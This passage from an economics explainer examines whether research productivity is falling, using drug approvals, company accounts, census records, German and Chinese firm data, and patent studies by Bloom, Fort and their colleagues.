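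Since then the gains seem to have stopped. The FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2017, 50 in 2021 and 46 in 2025, with no upward trend in between. Spending in the PhRMA survey rose from $71 billion in 2017 to $102 billion in 2021, much faster than pay. Worldwide spending grew 11.5 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024, to nearly $288 billion, according to BioSpace's *Undeterred by Political, Economic Headwinds, Pharma Ups R&D Investment in 2024 and Beyond* (2025). The IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports that spending was lower in 2025 but still high. Research productivity has therefore probably fallen again since 2017, though much more slowly than before 2007.

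The recovery after 2007 is less certain because the PhRMA survey leaves out a lot of research. It covers PhRMA's members and excludes what foreign companies spend abroad. In a 2024 estimate cited by the drug company Janssen, Chandra and colleagues put research spending by 4,191 companies around the world at $276 billion in 2021, nearly three times the survey's total. The FDA's list includes drugs from all of these companies. If small biotechnology firms outside the survey now discover a larger share of new drugs than they did in 2007, research effort has grown faster than the survey shows, and the recovery is smaller than it appears.

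Approvals per researcher can also fall for reasons other than a shortage of ideas. A new drug usually has to compete with good, cheap treatments that did not exist in 1970, and regulators ask for more evidence of safety. Bloom and colleagues mention another possible cause, that companies increasingly repeat one another's failed projects.

Bloom and his coauthors treat the drug count as less important than their studies of diseases, because it gives every drug the same weight. Equal weighting matters more now that half of new approvals are for rare diseases. In 2025, 23 of the 46 drugs approved were for conditions that each affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. A drug for one of these conditions may greatly help a few thousand patients and barely change national life expectancy, yet it counts as much as a cholesterol pill that millions take.

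## Company data: Compustat, census records and patents

Company accounts give a wider sample than chips, crops and medicines. They can also help address a doubt that Bloom, Jones and colleagues raise about their own case studies in the working paper. If the number of chipmakers had risen eighteenfold, each might be doing as much research as ever on its own kind of chip, and improving it just as fast.

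The economists used Compustat, a commercial database of public companies' accounts. They calculated research effort as before, and took each company's growth in sales, stock-market value or employment as a sign of new ideas. Share prices tend to rise when a company wins a patent, and companies with more patents tend to grow faster afterwards. Economic theory also links new ideas to company size, because a company that finds a better way to make something can undercut its rivals, sell more and hire more people. Its sales per worker may not rise, because in standard models workers move between companies until wages, and therefore sales per worker, are equal everywhere.

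The economists started with 15,128 companies that had reported research spending since 1980, and averaged each company's growth over the 1980s, the 1990s, 2000–2007 and 2010–2015. They left out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis. A company needed at least three years of growth figures in a decade and positive average growth, since negative growth would imply negative research productivity. It also had to meet both conditions in at least two consecutive decades. The table shows the fall in research productivity, with the number of companies in brackets.

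| Measure of growth | Two decades | Three decades | Four decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 3.9-fold (1,712) | 9.2-fold (469) | 40-fold (149) |
| Stock-market value | 3.4-fold (1,124) | 6.3-fold (335) | 14-fold (125) |
| Employment | 2.8-fold (1,395) | 18-fold (319) | 32-fold (101) |
| Sales per worker | 2.2-fold (1,444) | 2.5-fold (337) | 3.5-fold (109) |

The column headings can mislead. Neighbouring decade averages are only ten years apart, so the 3.9-fold fall took ten years and the 40-fold fall took thirty. The average fall across the whole table is about 9 percent a year, or 15-fold over thirty years.

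Research productivity varied widely across companies. Measured by sales, it rose at 22 percent of the companies with two decades of data, 12 percent of those with three and 15 percent of those with four. Fewer than 5 percent in any group had roughly constant productivity, which the economists defined as a change of less than 1 percent a year. The data are so noisy that few companies would fall within that range even if productivity were constant on average. The decline at about four companies in five is stronger evidence against the constant-productivity hypothesis.

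### Ageing companies, takeovers and a suspicious row

Research productivity fell 9.2-fold over three decades, partly because research effort rose and partly because sales growth slowed. The 3.8-fold rise in research effort would have reduced productivity 3.8-fold if sales growth had held steady, but sales growth dropped to about 40 percent of its earlier rate (3.8/9.2).

Young companies often grow fast and then slow down, whether or not they are short of ideas, and many join the stock market during the fast phase. Even if ageing explains the whole slowdown in growth, the 3.8-fold fall in research productivity, or 6.7 percent a year, remains. Ageing could therefore account for much of the decline in research productivity, but not all.

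The rise in research effort is also hard to interpret. If a company goes from one product to ten, with 100 researchers on each, and sales of each product still grow by 5 percent a year, its measured research productivity falls tenfold, although every product does as well as before. The same problem makes national figures unreliable. Bloom and colleagues mention in a footnote that some growth models let the number of products per company change, but they can't correct for this with their data. On this point the studies of single technologies are stronger evidence, even though the company data are broader.

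Takeovers distort the figures too. When one company buys another, its sales jump in that decade, and its research budget is larger in every later one. Sales per worker is a useful check because a merger doesn't automatically raise it. On that measure, productivity fell only 2.5-fold over three decades, or 4.5 percent a year, close to the roughly 5 percent for the whole US economy. In the online appendix, Bloom and colleagues get 3.4 and 3.8 percent with their two alternative divisors. For anyone who doubts that bigger companies are more inventive, these numbers are probably a better guide than the 9.2-fold fall.

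Research productivity fell at similar rates regardless of how long companies lasted. It fell by 13.6 percent a year for the two-decade group, 11.1 percent for the three-decade group and 12.3 percent for companies that lasted four decades, which are a tiny and successful minority.

The exclusion of shrinking companies is a bigger worry, because it removed more than half of the companies with three decades of data. When the economists included them by counting any growth below 1 percent as 1 percent, the sample rose from 469 companies to 986 and productivity fell 7.9-fold instead of 9.2-fold. Limiting extremely high growth rates as well reduced the decline to 6.0-fold, and using each company's median growth gave 6.3-fold. Two stricter rules made the decline steeper, at 11.6-fold among companies whose research had increased and 17.9-fold when the economists dropped every company with any negative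 growth.

One of the checks looks like a mistake. The main averages give more weight to companies with more researchers, and a row labelled "unweighted averages" should give the result without those weights. But its figures (3.8, 6.7 percent, 9.2 and 11.1 percent) match the main result to the last digit. Weighted and unweighted averages of 469 very different companies are very unlikely to match so exactly, so the row probably repeats the main result by accident. The online appendix doesn't explain it. The share of companies with falling productivity counts each company once, so it gives some reassurance that the decline isn't confined to a few giants, but it doesn't replace the missing average.

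### Census records, Germany and China

Bloom and colleagues repeated the analysis with confidential US census data on about 1,300 manufacturers and found that research productivity fell by about 8 percent a year. The data include private companies and the American subsidiaries of foreign ones. They come from compulsory government surveys that officials check against tax data, so companies have less reason to adjust their research figures to please investors. But there are only 2,700 observations, so the average company appears about twice. The census data also address only the doubts about company accounts, and leave open those about ageing and the growing number of products.

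The United States might also be a special case, since its growth after the Second World War was unusually fast and could have been expected to slow. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the same method to Germany and China. For Germany they used an innovation survey covering 1992 to 2017, in which half the companies have 31 employees or fewer. For China they used companies listed on the domestic stock market between 2001 and 2019. Most German companies had no available market value, so they used sales of new products instead.

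| Measure of growth | Germany: research effort | Germany: productivity | China: research effort | China: productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8% | −7.8% | +21.4% | −27.3% |
| Employment | +2.8% | −7.0% | +24.0% | −15.4% |
| Sales per worker | +1.5% | −2.4% | +21.0% | −23.1% |
| Sales of new products | +4.9% | −3.7% | | |
| Stock-market value | | | +21.2% | −29.3% |

Research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 percent a year in Germany, a rate that halves it in about 13 years, and by 23.8 percent a year in China, which halves it in about three.

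The German figures for new products come closest to measuring ideas. Research effort rose by more than productivity fell, so sales of new products were growing slightly faster than before, although only 230 companies had enough data. Boeing and Hünermund found that larger companies with big research budgets account for most of the average German decline, so the lack of an unweighted average for the United States matters more.

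In China, most of the fall in research productivity reflects rapid growth in research effort, which rose by more than 21 percent a year, or over eightfold in a decade. The share of listed companies doing any research rose from 40 to 91 percent. No economy could have turned that increase into proportionally faster growth. When Boeing and Hünermund compared 2010–2014 with 2015–2019, the fall was only 7.3 percent a year, and they warn against projecting the higher figure forward.

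### More patents for each research dollar

All of these studies relate research spending directly to growth. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) instead asked separately whether research still produces ideas, which they measured by patents, and whether ideas still produce growth.

They linked US patents to census records of nearly all private companies with employees, from 1977 to 2021. Because a patent can take years to approve, they counted only those that companies had applied for by 2016. To adjust for quality, they also counted how often other companies' patents cited each patent within five years, and how many patents were "breakthroughs", the 5 percent whose wording was most unlike that of earlier patents and most like that of later ones.

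Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their 1977–1981 level. Citations and breakthroughs per dollar also ended higher, although breakthroughs surged during the computer and internet boom and then fell back. Fort and colleagues adjusted spending for consumer prices rather than pay. Adjusting for pay would have made the rise steeper, so this choice can't explain why their result differs from that of Bloom and colleagues.

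A change in which companies were surveyed may explain part of the rise. The calculation covers only companies in the government's research surveys, and until 1992 these concentrated on manufacturers known to do research. The surveys then added many smaller companies and other industries. If the added companies produced more patents per dollar than the original manufacturers, the ratio would have risen even if no company had become better at research.

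Among listed companies, patents per dollar fell slightly. Manufacturers' share of patents dropped from 78 percent in the late 1970s to 30 percent in the 2010s, and patenting shifted towards smaller companies and service industries, which are less likely to be listed. The share of patents that Fort and colleagues could match to listed companies fell from 63 to 55 percent. Listed companies' research spending, which includes research abroad, rose more than fourfold, compared with 2.9-fold for all companies. Together these differences are enough to turn a 1.5-fold rise in patents per dollar across all companies into a small fall among listed ones (1.5 × 55/63 × 2.9/4 ≈ 0.95). They are less of a problem for the Compustat study, which compares each company with its own past, but they mean it follows a shrinking part of American invention.

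Fort and colleagues then estimated how many more patents a company gets when it raises its research spending. A 10 percent increase in spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents in the late 1970s and about 5 percent more in 2012–2016. This elasticity rose from 0.26 to 0.48 according to the main text, or to 0.51 according to the appendix. Both later figures are well below one, so a company that doubles its research spending gets far less than twice the patents.

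A company's patents might also decline for reasons unrelated to its budget. To test this, Fort and colleagues estimated the average change in patenting in each five-year period after accounting for research. They did this in 18 ways, varying the measure of patents, the measure of research and the set of companies, and found a statistically significant long-run decline in only two. But one of the two is the most obvious version, which compares ordinary patents with research spending. They accept that this result gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to obtain.

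That version also produced the rise in elasticity from 0.26 to 0.48. A higher elasticity favours companies with large research budgets, while the general decline affects all companies. Together, the two results could mean that the number of patents produced from a given budget rose at large laboratories and fell at small ones.

### Has a patent kept its meaning?

Bloom and his co-authors argued in 2020 that patent counts are a poor guide to long-run trends because the meaning of a patent has changed. If the patent office becomes more lenient, or companies file patents mainly to block competitors, the count goes up without any more invention.

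Fort and colleagues respond in two ways to the concern that patents now contain less innovation. First, they measure patent quality using citations and breakthroughs. Citations can rise simply because there are more later patents to cite earlier ones, but breakthroughs are less affected by this problem. Second, they test whether patents have become a worse predictor of growth, as they should have if they contain less innovation, and find no such weakening. In 1977–1982, a company whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster had 1.2 percentage points more growth in sales per worker over five years. In 2012–2017, the difference was 3.7 points.

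This test is reasonable, but it can't show that the patents caused the growth. A company that is doing well for other reasons can afford more patent lawyers. The link is also much weaker when the economists measure growth in total sales and allow for changes in employment. The same 10 points then went with 0.2 points of extra growth at the start and 0.6 at the end. The finding is also fairly new. In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) say an earlier version of the study suggested that patents translate into growth less effectively than they once did.

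Fort and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Companies keep many inventions secret, and these could be getting scarcer while patents multiply. But the researchers' matching of patents to companies got slightly worse over time, which would make the rise in patents per dollar look too small.

### Other reasons for slow growth

If research still leads to patents and patents are still associated with growth, something else must be holding growth down. Fort and colleagues calculate that patents predict about 2 percentage points of sales growth at patenting companies in both 2007–2012 and 2012–2017. Actual sales fell by 6 percent in the first period, as shrinking employment subtracted 5 points and other factors subtracted 3. Sales rose by 6 percent in the second, as employment added 5 points and other factors subtracted 1.

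These other factors are whatever the calculation leaves over, so it doesn't identify a cause. Fort and colleagues suggest that companies may be learning less from one another's ideas, perhaps because very large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. The data may also omit sales when an American company designs a product but manufactures it or books its profits abroad.

Ando and colleagues propose that innovations become obsolete faster than they used to. Using census data on manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the extra revenue from another dollar of accumulated research had roughly doubled. Interest rates and the after-tax cost of research had fallen over the same period, so companies should have kept investing until the return fell too. Ando and colleagues infer that companies now need a higher return because rivals overtake their products sooner, as Apple and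 Google overtook Nokia in phones. Research can then be very profitable for the successful company but add much less to total growth, because some of the profit comes at the expense of rivals.

They also doubt that research productivity could fall by 8 to 10 percent a year without managers noticing and cutting their budgets. But rising demand can make the research worth paying for despite the decline, as it did for chips.

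### Where the two papers disagree

Fort and colleagues don't dispute the basic trend. In their own data, growth in sales per worker has been roughly flat since 1977, while research spending has tripled. They also acknowledge that more patents doesn't necessarily mean faster growth in the stock of patents, just as corn yields rose by a steady number of bushels each year but by a shrinking percentage.

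The main disagreement is over what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that less growth per researcher means fewer ideas per researcher, whatever the cause. Fort and colleagues count patents, so by their measure ideas can be plentiful while something else slows growth.

There is also a possible conflict of fact. In the formula from the chip study, research productivity is α × A^(−β). Multiplying by the level of technology, A, gives the absolute amount that each researcher adds:

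*addition to A per researcher = α × A^(1−β)*

When β is below 1, as it is for chips, each researcher adds more than before even though growth per researcher falls, but when β is above 1, each adds less. Bloom and colleagues put β at about 3 for the US economy, so each researcher should be adding much less, yet patents per dollar have risen.

Both can be true if extra patents raise productivity only a little. If a 1 percent larger stock of patents raises productivity by s percent, then β measured in patents is 3 × s, and patents per researcher can rise as long as s is below one third. In the study by Fort and colleagues, the link between a company's patents and its sales per worker ranges from 0.12 to 0.47, which includes values on both sides of that threshold. Those figures leave out any gains to other companies from the same patents, so they can't establish whether s is below one third.
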